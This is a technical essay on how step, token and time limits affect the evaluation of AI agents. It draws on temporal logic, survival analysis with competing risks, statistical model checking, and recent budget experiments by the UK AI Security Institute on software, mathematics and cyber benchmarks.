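A robot that stops ten centimetres short of its goal fails, and so does one that never moves. STL's robustness value distinguishes them by measuring how far a signal is from changing the verdict. For a condition such as "distance below 1 metre", the value at each moment is 1 minus the distance. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. The requirement holds if the result is positive and fails if it is negative.

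The missing part of an unfinished recording could take many values, so Deshmukh and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound on the final result. Suppose a robot must come within 1 metre of its goal in 10 seconds, in an arena where it can never be more than 20 metres from the goal.

| Recording so far | Closest approach | Possible robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 3 m | −2 to 1 | open |
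| 6 seconds | 0.4 m | 0.6 to 1 | met |
| 10 seconds | 3 m | −2 | missed |

If both bounds are positive, the requirement is met whatever happens next, and if both are negative, it has failed. If zero lies between them, the verdict is still open. As the recording grows, the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall. In an example from *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), the upper bound for a speed signal has dropped to 0 by time 20, so nothing later in the signal can raise the final value above 0.

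Working out the bounds part by part can give too wide a range when a formula uses the same signal twice, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that this method gives the exact range. Let x be an unrecorded value between −1 and 1. The robustness of "x > 0 or not x > 0" is the larger of x and −x, which is never negative, but combining the separate ranges gives −1 to 1. The calculated range always contains the true one, so any final verdict based on it is correct, though it may come late. LTL3 verdicts on compound formulas have the same problem when a scorer combines them clause by clause.

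Using robustness doesn't solve the problem with settle if the requirement has no deadline. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that FG and GF become equivalent here, as they do under LTLf, so the robustness of both is the value at the last recorded moment. The graded score on settle therefore adds only how healthy the service was at that moment.

### Scores that fall with time

Under a ten-step deadline, a recovery after ten steps passes, but one after eleven fails just as one after a thousand does. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) argues that "near" and "far" are matters of degree. The alternative is discounting, which gives a requirement a lower score the longer it takes to be met.

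*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) defines a discounting function η, which gives each delay i a value between 0 and 1, always decreases, and tends to 0 as i grows. Two examples are η(i) = 1/(i + 1) and η(i) = 0.9^i. If g is a plain fact such as "at the goal", the discounted "eventually", F_η g, has the value η(i), where i is the first step at which g holds. In the running example, the agent reaches its goal at step 5, which scores 1/6 with the first function and about 0.59 with the second.

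An unfinished run now has a limited range of possible scores. After 4 observed steps without the goal, the agent could reach it at step 4 at the earliest, so its score with the first function lies between 0 and 1/5. More generally, after N steps without success, the score is at most η(N). With η(i) = 0.9^i, this maximum drops below 0.01 after 44 steps, so the evaluator can stop the run knowing the score is almost zero.

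If the evaluator then sets a pass mark, the score again imposes a deadline. With η(i) = 0.9^i and a pass mark of 0.5, an agent passes exactly when it reaches the goal by step 6. Almagor and colleagues use this to check a model of a system against a pass mark. Once η(i) is low enough, the checker can treat all later steps alike, which keeps the number of cases finite. For exponential discounting, the problem is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. Adding an operator that averages two scores makes some of these problems undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

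For respond, the evaluator has to decide whether to discount the "always" as well. With an ordinary "always", G(fault → F_η healthy) has the score of the slowest recovery. In the twelve-step run, that is the recovery from the two-step outage, which scores 1/3. A slower recovery after the recording ends could still lower the score toward 0, and the score would be 0 if the service never recovered.

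Discounting the "always" makes later violations count less. With 1/(i + 1) for both operators, the outage at step 2 lowers the score to 1 − 1/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 7/9. A fault at step 12 or later could not bring it below 12/13, even if the service never recovered, so 7/9 is the exact score for the infinite run. It is already final after five observed steps. A service that crashes permanently at step 12 would get the same score as one that never crashes again. Discounting gives a definite number here by making the future almost irrelevant, which suits a customer who mostly cares about the next few minutes but is a poor way to judge lasting stability.

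Almagor and colleagues also allow the discount to tend to another value, such as 1/2, for someone who is undecided, rather than pessimistic, about the far future. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) extends discounting to questions about what groups of agents can achieve, where a strategy scores higher if it reaches a goal sooner.

### A bound without a number

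An evaluator may want to rule out unlimited waits without having a particular deadline in mind. *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) explains that people leave the number out because a component's response time may depend in a complicated way on the size of the request, and "eventually" avoids having to specify that relationship. But "eventually" also allows components whose response time has no bound.

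Kupferman and colleagues add a "prompt eventually" operator, F_p, to LTL. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if there is some number k such that every run satisfies the formula with F≤k in place of F_p. Nobody has to know k, but the same k must work for all runs.

Requiring one deadline k for every run is stricter than requiring each run to settle eventually. For example, suppose a service starts out healthy and has at most one outage, which lasts one step and can come at any later time. Every run eventually settles. But for any k, there is a run in which the outage comes after k healthy steps, so that run has not settled by step k. The service therefore satisfies FG healthy but not F_p G healthy.

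No set of test runs can decide such a requirement. In any finite set of runs that settle, the latest settling step is a bound for that set, but the next run could take longer. Proving promptness requires a model of the system, and Kupferman and colleagues show that checking a finite model for promptness is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. Their method divides each run into blocks of alternating colours and requires every prompt obligation to be met within two blocks. If no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k steps.

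For an evaluator, then, "prompt" is a useful thing to ask of a design but not of a recording.

### Is the deadline just another arbitrary limit?

A sceptic could say that a deadline solves nothing, because someone still has to pick a number and has only moved it from the test settings to the requirement. Kupferman and colleagues make the related complaint that in many applications nobody knows the right bound in advance, because it depends on a system that may not exist yet or may change later.

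The complaint is fair, but a cut-off counts from the start of the run, while a deadline counts from each fault. A cut-off therefore leaves much more time after an early fault than after a late one. In the twelve-step example, a cut after 8 steps leaves five more steps on record after the first outage begins at step 2, and none after the second begins at step 7. A two-step deadline allows the same time for both outages, and its verdicts don't change if the evaluator keeps recording for longer.

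An operator can also justify a deadline such as "recover within five minutes and stay up for an hour" by how long customers will wait or what a contract requires. A cut-off usually can't be justified this way. One chosen to limit computing costs, for example, doesn't reflect what users need. If there is no good reason to choose a particular deadline, the evaluator can publish the recovery and holding times, mark those cut short by the end of the recording, and let readers apply their own deadlines.

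## What a sample of cut-off runs can show about eventual success

Where no deadline makes sense, an evaluator may still want to know how often an agent would eventually succeed. Suppose the evaluator runs an agent 100 times on the same data transfer. In 60 runs, the agent completes the transfer. In 10, it deletes the only copy of the data, which puts the goal out of reach for good. The other 30 runs hit the step limit with the transfer unfinished but still possible. At least three success rates fit this record:

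| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60% | How often did the agent reach the goal within the limit? |
| 60 of 70 | 86% | Of the runs with a known outcome, how many were successes? |
| 60 to 90 of 100 | 60% to 90% | How many of these runs would have reached the goal without a limit? |

The 60% is also a lower bound on eventual success, because it counts all 30 cut-off runs as failures. Counting them all as successes gives 90%, so the eventual success rate is between 60% and 90% however those runs would have ended. Dropping the cut-off runs gives 86%, which equals the eventual success rate only if about 26 of the 30 would have gone on to succeed.

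These bounds resemble the pass rates under the strong and weak views, except that the weak pass rate for reach is always 100%. The upper bound is 90% here only because the evaluator assumes that deleted data stays deleted and records the 10 lost runs separately. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. A reader who learns only that 60 runs passed and 40 failed must set the upper bound at 100%.

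The bounds describe these 100 runs. For the agent's success rate in general, sampling error widens them to roughly 50% and 96% at the 95% confidence level. More runs of the same length would reduce the sampling error but can't close the 30-point gap between the bounds. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the sampling error would be about one percentage point on each side.

Without assumptions, the bounds for respond and settle are always 0% and 100%. The statistical methods for cut-off runs need an event that a finite trace can confirm, such as reaching the goal.

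### Runs stopped at different limits

Statisticians call a run censored if observation stops before the event of interest occurs. The record then contains only a lower bound on the time to the event. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and agent evaluators can borrow their methods.

The basic tool is the survival curve, which gives the share of runs in which the event has not happened by each step. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates this curve. For each step, it divides the number of events by the number of runs still under observation and subtracts the result from 1. It then multiplies the results for all steps so far to get the curve's value at that step. A run cut off at step 20 counts in the denominator up to step 20 and then drops out.

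Agent runs usually need something more, because a run that has lost its data can no longer succeed. Success and irrecoverable failure are competing risks, meaning that whichever happens first rules out the other. The right quantity is then the cumulative incidence of each outcome, which *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) defines as the probability that this outcome comes first and comes by time t. For outcome k it is

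F_k(t) = Σ_{s ≤ t} h_k(s) × Π_{r < s} (1 − h(r)).

Here h_k(s) is the hazard of outcome k, the chance that a run still undecided before step s ends in k at that step. The total hazard h(r) is the sum of the hazards of all outcomes at step r. The product is the share of runs still undecided when step s begins.

For a small calculation, suppose the evaluator assigned the limits in the data-transfer example by lot before the runs started, 20 steps for half of them and 40 for the rest. Treating each block of 20 steps as one step of the formula, the record might look like this:

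| Steps | Undecided runs at the start | Reach the goal | Lose the data | Cut off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 100 | 50 | 6 | 22 |
| 21–40 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

The totals are again 60 successes, 10 data losses and 30 undecided runs. After 20 steps, 44% of the runs are undecided. The evaluator keeps watching half of them, and of these 22 runs, 10 reach the goal and 4 lose the data. If the unwatched half would have done equally well, steps 21 to 40 add 44% × 10/22 = 20 points to success and 44% × 4/22 = 8 points to data loss. The estimates for step 40 are therefore 70% success, 14% lost data and 16% undecided, and the bounds on eventual success narrow to 70% and 86%, before sampling error. The raw 60% was too low for a 40-step limit because it assumed that none of the 22 runs stopped at step 20 would have succeeded by step 40.

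Weighting gives the same answer. Each run had a one-in-two chance of getting the longer limit, so every outcome observed after step 20 counts double, which gives 50 + 2 × 10 = 70.

A common mistake is to treat the lost-data runs as censored and calculate a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each outcome. This gives 73% success and 23% lost data by step 40, which add up to 112% with the 16% undecided. The error arises because the method treats runs that have lost their data as if they could still succeed at the usual rate. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of patient survival, also warns against using separate curves for competing causes of death.

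*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies random limits and weighting to AI agents. Before each task, its method predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. The bounds should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. Checking every bound would take too many resources, so the method runs each task up to its bound with some probability π and otherwise skips the run. If an observed run misses its bound, the miss counts 1/π times. With π = 1/4, for example, each observed miss counts as four, to represent itself and three unobserved misses. Counting every unobserved run as a miss would make the bounds too cautious, and ignoring those runs would make them too low.

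Every run must have some chance of being observed, because no weight can make up for runs that never could be. Lotan and colleagues found that weights alone still made the bounds too cautious, so they add a correction that uses a model's predictions about unobserved runs and averages out to zero even if the model is wrong. In experiments on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, the corrected method came closer to the 90% target, and its bounds were lower. However, the software experiment predicted the number of logged interactions in a run, which may differ from the time to a correct fix.

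The method also avoids the hardest part of judging eventual success, which is determining what would have happened later. An evaluator can tell whether a run succeeded within its bound by the time the run reaches that bound.

### Stopping that depends on how the run is going

Counting late outcomes double was valid because a lottery had set the limits. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) state the general condition that, for a given task, the stopping time must be independent of when the outcome would have become clear. A fixed step budget meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they seem to be failing violates it.

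Suppose every run had a limit of 40 steps, but a monitor stopped 22 of them at step 20 because the agent kept repeating the same command. The table and the 70% estimate would be the same, but if those agents were in endless loops, the true success rate at 40 steps would be 60%. The evaluator therefore has to know why each run stopped, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

A limit that looks fixed can also break the condition. Under a token limit, agents that write long messages get fewer steps than concise ones. If those agents are less likely to succeed, a survival curve measured in steps is biased. Measuring time in tokens avoids this bias because every run then has the same limit.

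When an agent gives up and ends its own run, treating that run as censored means assuming the agent would have done as well as those still trying, which rewards it for quitting hard tasks. Giving up should be treated as another competing outcome, as Bouke does by separating safe stopping from both completion and failure.

Raghu and colleagues met this problem in 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of these, 163 were completed, 145 hit the step limit, and 192 ended because the software could not parse the agent's output. The researchers excluded these 192 runs because they thought malformed output was probably correlated with failure. Excluding them protects the independence condition, but the remaining results describe only runs without malformed output. If the 192 outcomes count as unknown, the assumption-free bounds on the success rate are 67 percentage points apart. If they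 count as failures, because the agent's own output ended the run, the gap is 29 points.

The cut-off runs lasted 30.0 steps on average and the completed ones 9.88. Raghu and colleagues consider this consistent with harder tasks using up the budget. That may well be true, but the lengths are weak evidence for it, because any run that hits a step limit is as long as the limit.

The opposite error is to call a run censored when the task itself has ended. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delayed gratification. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received 2. Agents took the early reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs across eight models (16.6%, although the paper gives 17.6%). The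 paper labels the agents that waited to the end as censored at step 20. But those agents had completed the task, so their outcome was fully known.

The mislabelling does not affect the survival curve up to step 20, where the curve is just the share of agents still waiting. It would matter if somebody used the curve to predict when the remaining agents would take the reward, because there was no reward left to take. The time-based analysis also shows when agents took the reward. The rate of taking it right at the start was 6.2%, more than a third of the overall rate, which a pass rate at step 20 would not have shown.

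Even when the limit is fixed, knowing about it may change how agents behave. *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, reports the share of trials that each agent solves within 5, 10, 15 minutes and so on. All these figures come from runs with the full limit, which is 190 minutes for most agents. In one of the benchmark's two test settings, the ranking of the agents depends on the time budget chosen. But the agents can see how much time remains and pace themselves for the full limit. An agent that solves few puzzles in the first 30 minutes of a three-hour session might do better if it knew it had only 30 minutes. Bouke likewise notes that when agents know their budget, the estimates are valid for the limit used but don't carry over to another limit. In the audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

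### Beyond the last cut-off

Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs with the same limit of 40 steps, and their records are identical through step 40, with 60 successes, 10 failures and 30 undecided runs. If all of the first agent's undecided runs would succeed at step 41 and none of the second's ever would, their eventual success rates are 90% and 60%. No statistical method can distinguish the two agents from these records. The same argument works for any cut-off and any number of runs. To estimate a rate between the bounds, the evaluator needs a model of what happens after the cut-off.

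The simplest model assumes that an undecided run has the same chance s of success and f of irrecoverable failure at every step, which makes the eventual success rate s/(s + f). With 60 successes and 10 failures, the estimate is 60/70, or 86%, the same figure as from dropping the cut-off runs. Someone who reports 86% as the eventual success rate is therefore relying on a model of this kind, perhaps without realising it. A different model might assume that 20 of the 30 undecided runs are in endless loops and that the other 10 will succeed and fail in the same ratio as before, which gives an estimate of 69%.

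The success rate at a cut-off also depends on how fast runs are decided. In a numerical example by Bouke, two competing outcomes each have a 1% chance per attempt. After ten attempts, each has happened in 9.2% of runs. If both chances are 10%, the figure is 44.6%. Without a limit on attempts, each outcome would happen in 50% of runs in both cases. Two agents can thus have the same eventual success rate but very different scores at a ten-attempt cut-off.

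The shape of the success curve before the cut-off gives some guidance. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has fitted a curve to success rates censored by a token limit. A curve that levels off suggests that many of the remaining runs are stuck. But pooled curves are easy to misread when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success in each block of 20 steps, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The success rate among undecided runs is 27.5% in the first block, about 21% in the second and 15% in the third. Each run's chances stay the same, but the pooled rate falls as easy tasks are solved and leave the sample, which can make the agents look as if they are getting worse.

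A debate about "time horizons" involved the same confusion. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, plots an agent's success rate against the time a human needs for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per human-minute of work, like the decay of a radioactive atom. Later analyses, including one by Ord, found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve can't show whether the risk falls, because with enough variation between tasks, falling, constant and rising risks can all produce the same gently sloping curve.

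Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Suppose 50% of runs at a given task length succeed. If all tasks of that length are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used this difference to separate variation between tasks from changes in risk when reanalysing two public METR datasets with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs.

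None of the 95% intervals in the formal analysis gave evidence of a falling risk. For the five leading models in the older dataset, the results counted against a constant or falling risk. Results from the newer dataset were less clear. Runs from different batches also counted against a constant or falling risk for three of the five leading models that could be analysed, but when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times, the results did not do so for any of the ten leading models. These results depend on several assumptions, including that repeated runs are independent given the task and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. METR's data can't be used to test the second assumption because each task has only one length.

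An evaluator who uses a step limit should run each task several times, because if 30 of 100 runs hit the limit, it matters whether those runs are spread across all the tasks or concentrated in the same few.

### Why no number of samples is enough

A model might be wrong, so a guarantee that holds in every environment would be better. Learning theorists usually ask for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a finite number of interactions, with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm finds a strategy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an algorithm can do this for an LTL formula in every environment, with a reasonable number of samples, only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula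 holds. Reach, respond and settle don't meet this condition, and neither does "never hits a person".

A small example shows why. An agent stands in a room with two levers. Each pull of the correct lever has probability p of opening a door to the goal. Each pull of the wrong lever has probability p of opening a trapdoor, which drops the agent into a pit it can't leave. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that keeps pulling the correct lever reaches the goal with probability 1 for any p > 0. But until the door or trapdoor opens during training, the levers look identical and the agent can only guess which is correct.

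The chance of seeing a door open in N pulls is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. To be right with probability 1 − δ, an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, that is 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on this problem, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal strategy as p shrank.

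With a deadline, p is less of a problem. If the agent has only ten pulls and p is tiny, it will probably fail with either lever, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chance of success. "Reach the goal within k steps" is therefore learnable. A deadline on each recovery does not make respond learnable, because the requirement still covers faults at every future step.

Some algorithms replace the LTL formula with a proxy that has adjustable parameters. The best strategy for the proxy becomes the best one for the formula as the parameters approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that no algorithm can reach that limit.

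The theorem is about learning a strategy, but evaluating a fixed agent runs into the same obstacle. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin tossed until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if the coin has any chance of landing heads, and 0 if it has none. After 1,000 tails in a row, that probability could still be either 0 or 1, because a coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of heads produces 1,000 straight tails 37% of the time.

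### What an evaluator has to know in advance

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate how likely a system is to satisfy a formula. It needs no prior knowledge of the system if the requirement has a deadline, but it always needs some if the requirement is unbounded. Which knowledge it needs depends on the method.

In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) require only a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. They assume that the system is a finite Markov chain, meaning that it has finitely many states and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. Once a run is in such a set without having reached the goal, it never will.

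It is hard to tell from a finite trace whether a run is trapped. Suppose a run keeps moving between states t and u. There might be a rare transition from u to the goal, which the run would eventually take. But if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of leaving each state 500 times without taking an existing exit is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. After that many departures without an escape, the checker can stop the run and record that it will never reach the goal. Without the lower bound, the exit could be so rare that even 500 million visits would probably miss it.

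A run may pass through many sets of states that look like traps, and the algorithm could misjudge each one. It halves the permitted chance of error with each new candidate, so the total is at most a chosen δ. For reach requirements, the estimated success rate is then, in expectation, at most δ below the true rate and never above it.

Daca and colleagues extend the method to all LTL formulas, including respond and settle, with an error of at most δ in either direction. Once the checker has identified the trap, settle holds if every state in it is healthy. If "fault" means "not healthy", respond holds if at least one state in the trap is healthy.

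Other assumptions also rule out a hidden exit:

| What the evaluator knows | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Minimum transition probability | an exit can't stay hidden for long |
| Minimum transition probability and number of states | gives a sufficient run length in advance, though often an impractically large one |
| Which transitions are possible | there are no unknown exits, and only the probabilities remain to be estimated |
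| Mixing time (how long the system takes to approach its long-run behaviour) | observations over a long enough period also describe the long run |

Kueffner and colleagues mostly assume that the possible transitions are known. They also found an error in many earlier methods that an evaluator of agents could easily repeat. Those methods collected samples, calculated a confidence interval, and collected more samples if the interval was too wide. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the evaluator checks after every batch and stops when the interval is narrow enough, the final interval can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. Kueffner and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however often the evaluator checks. On average, their software needed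 one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

These guarantees depend on the prior knowledge being correct. If a service can crash with probability one in a million per step, a checker would have to leave each healthy state about 4.6 million times to rule out a crash with 99% confidence. An evaluator who sets the minimum transition probability at 0.01 for convenience will get a confident verdict much sooner, but that verdict may be wrong.

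The trap test is also harder to apply to language-model agents, because it depends on states recurring. Such an agent's next action depends on the conversation so far, which grows with every step, so strictly speaking the agent never returns to the same state. The evaluator could treat two moments as the same state if, for example, the files and the last command are identical. An agent that has tried the same command 500 times would then look trapped. But the method's error bound applies only if the agent's chances of doing something new are the same on every attempt, and an agent that can read its 500 failures might try something else next.

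## Budget experiments with language-model agents

The most direct way to find out what an agent would have done after a cutoff is to raise the limit and let it continue. In 2025 and 2026, several groups did this with language-model agents, changing only the number of tokens, steps or minutes allowed.

Some budget experiments start a fresh run at each limit. Others let every run continue to the highest limit and then work out what it would have scored had it stopped earlier. This second approach costs less, and chance differences between runs can't distort the comparison between limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, uses it with limits in dollars. Its agents had no information about their budgets, so they could not pace themselves for the full limit.

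### The AI Security Institute's sweep

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a sweep covering software, mathematics, medicine, academic knowledge and cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes the sweep for general readers, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

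The main experiment used six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the conversation grew too long, a summary replaced its earlier parts. An agent could keep working after submitting an answer and submit again, up to 999 times. In five of the ten attempts, it was told whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it received only an acknowledgement of each submission.

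McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data, covering a partly different set of models, from two cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The token limits were 50 million and 100 million.

The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the level typical of published evaluations to the level in this experiment. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. A model is "still improving" if its score rose over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

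| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Mean gain (points) | Still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one or two |
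| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks, because the subset had only twelve tasks and the gain varied greatly between models.

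AISI's summary gives a much larger figure for software. It reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on maths and academic tasks. It doesn't state whether these are percentage points or relative increases. McFadyen and colleagues report their gains in points, but from different starting budgets, so their table has no matching figure for software.

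The summary's figures are probably relative increases, based on a rough check using FrontierMath, where the typical budget is 1 million tokens and the limit was 10 million. The models averaged 62.5% at the limit, after a gain of 11.7 points, so they must have averaged about 51% at 1 million. That is a relative increase of 23%, close to the summary's 22%. On the two software benchmarks, the models averaged about 66% at the highest budgets, so a 25% relative increase would be about 13 points.

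Even 13 points is ten times the TerminalBench gain in the table. Both figures can be right, because the 13-point gain is measured from 1 million tokens and the TerminalBench gain from 7.3 million. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens was missing a lot on these tasks, while one who stopped at 7 million was missing little.

### Tasks that agents solve only late

An average gain can hide tasks that no run solves until very late. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment on a subset of its private cyber tasks. The models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Stopping at 10 million would have made those tasks look beyond the models' abilities.

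The 8% also depends on the number of attempts. If a task has a small chance of an early solution, a few attempts may miss one that a hundred would find. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

In that experiment, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The extra tokens cost about $10 per run on average and always less than $60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. To choose a limit, AISI and Irregular suggest dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that are stuck. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible limit for someone who wants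 solutions cheaply, but tasks unsolved at that limit may still be solvable with a larger budget.

If the success curve is still rising at the highest limit, the last score is a lower bound on what the agent could achieve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated network attacks and found no plateau at any budget tested. In later data from McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models leveled off on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. They think the older of the two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its abilities, while the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the attack.

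*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) extends the range to 100,000–100 million tokens, on four benchmarks with four agent systems. It rates solutions with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The solutions kept improving throughout the range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller improvement than the one before. After that point, extending a run no longer improved solutions faster than repeated independent attempts did.

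A flat curve doesn't prove that the agent has reached its ceiling either. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if a separate language model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, this rule ended 31% of all runs, while only 0.3% used up their tokens, so raising the token limit further could hardly change the score. The rule probably saved a lot of money on hopeless runs, but it also prevented agents from recovering after they had repeated themselves that many times.

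### Why the longest tasks are cut off first

AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. The data cover 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

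AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These grow faster than the fitted power implies. Even with a power of 1.0, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the round figures imply about a thousand times as many. Longer tasks clearly need more tokens, but the round figures are a poor guide for setting a budget.

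Under a fixed token limit, agents can therefore make a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model in AISI's tests completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Failures caused by a limit are concentrated among the longest tasks, which also determine a model's time horizon.

AISI defines a model's 80% time horizon as the human completion time of tasks at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, published by The Decoder, reports that Lyptus Research found a similar effect using a 50% threshold. GPT-5.3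 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

The horizon rose sevenfold in AISI's experiment when the token budget rose twentyfold, and 3.4-fold in Lyptus's when the budget rose fivefold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon should have risen at least in proportion to the budget. So some long tasks are probably hard for reasons that more tokens don't fix, although AISI's suite also has few tasks long enough to show a larger rise.

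The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a horizon's doubling time from four months to two and a half. The trend steepens because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. If all models gained equally, their horizons would be longer but the slope would be the same.

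The later 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it extends past the longest task in the suite. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. With the 2.5-million limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A suite can't show where a model starts to fail if the model hardly ever fails, and AISI wrote in the same post that horizons become impossible to calculate without the limit. The evidence that the horizon is well above two hours is much stronger than the evidence for 14 hours in particular, and the 60% depends on similar estimates.

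AISI had kept the 2.5-million limit so that it could measure horizons at all and compare models over several years. That is a reasonable use of a low limit, as long as readers know that the result describes models working under it.

### When the limit changes the winner

A higher limit can also change which agent comes first. The clearest case is in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), which compares a new method for long-running automated research with existing ones on four tasks from the FrontierSWE software benchmark. The new method was behind the strongest alternative on all four tasks at 25% of the token budget, but ahead on all four at the full budget.

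*Stateless Language Agents* treats this result as a warning about short evaluations. The result also means that anyone who sets the budget after seeing the curves can choose which method wins, so a score at a single budget is weak evidence that one method is better.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares web agents with and without added memory. On Reddit tasks with the model Gemini 3 Flash, an agent with a memory module called AWM at first had a higher success rate than the plain agent. When the plain agent could take up to 25 steps, it overtook the AWM agent and still used fewer tokens. The AWM agent used more tokens per step, so giving both agents the same number of steps did not give them the same token budget.

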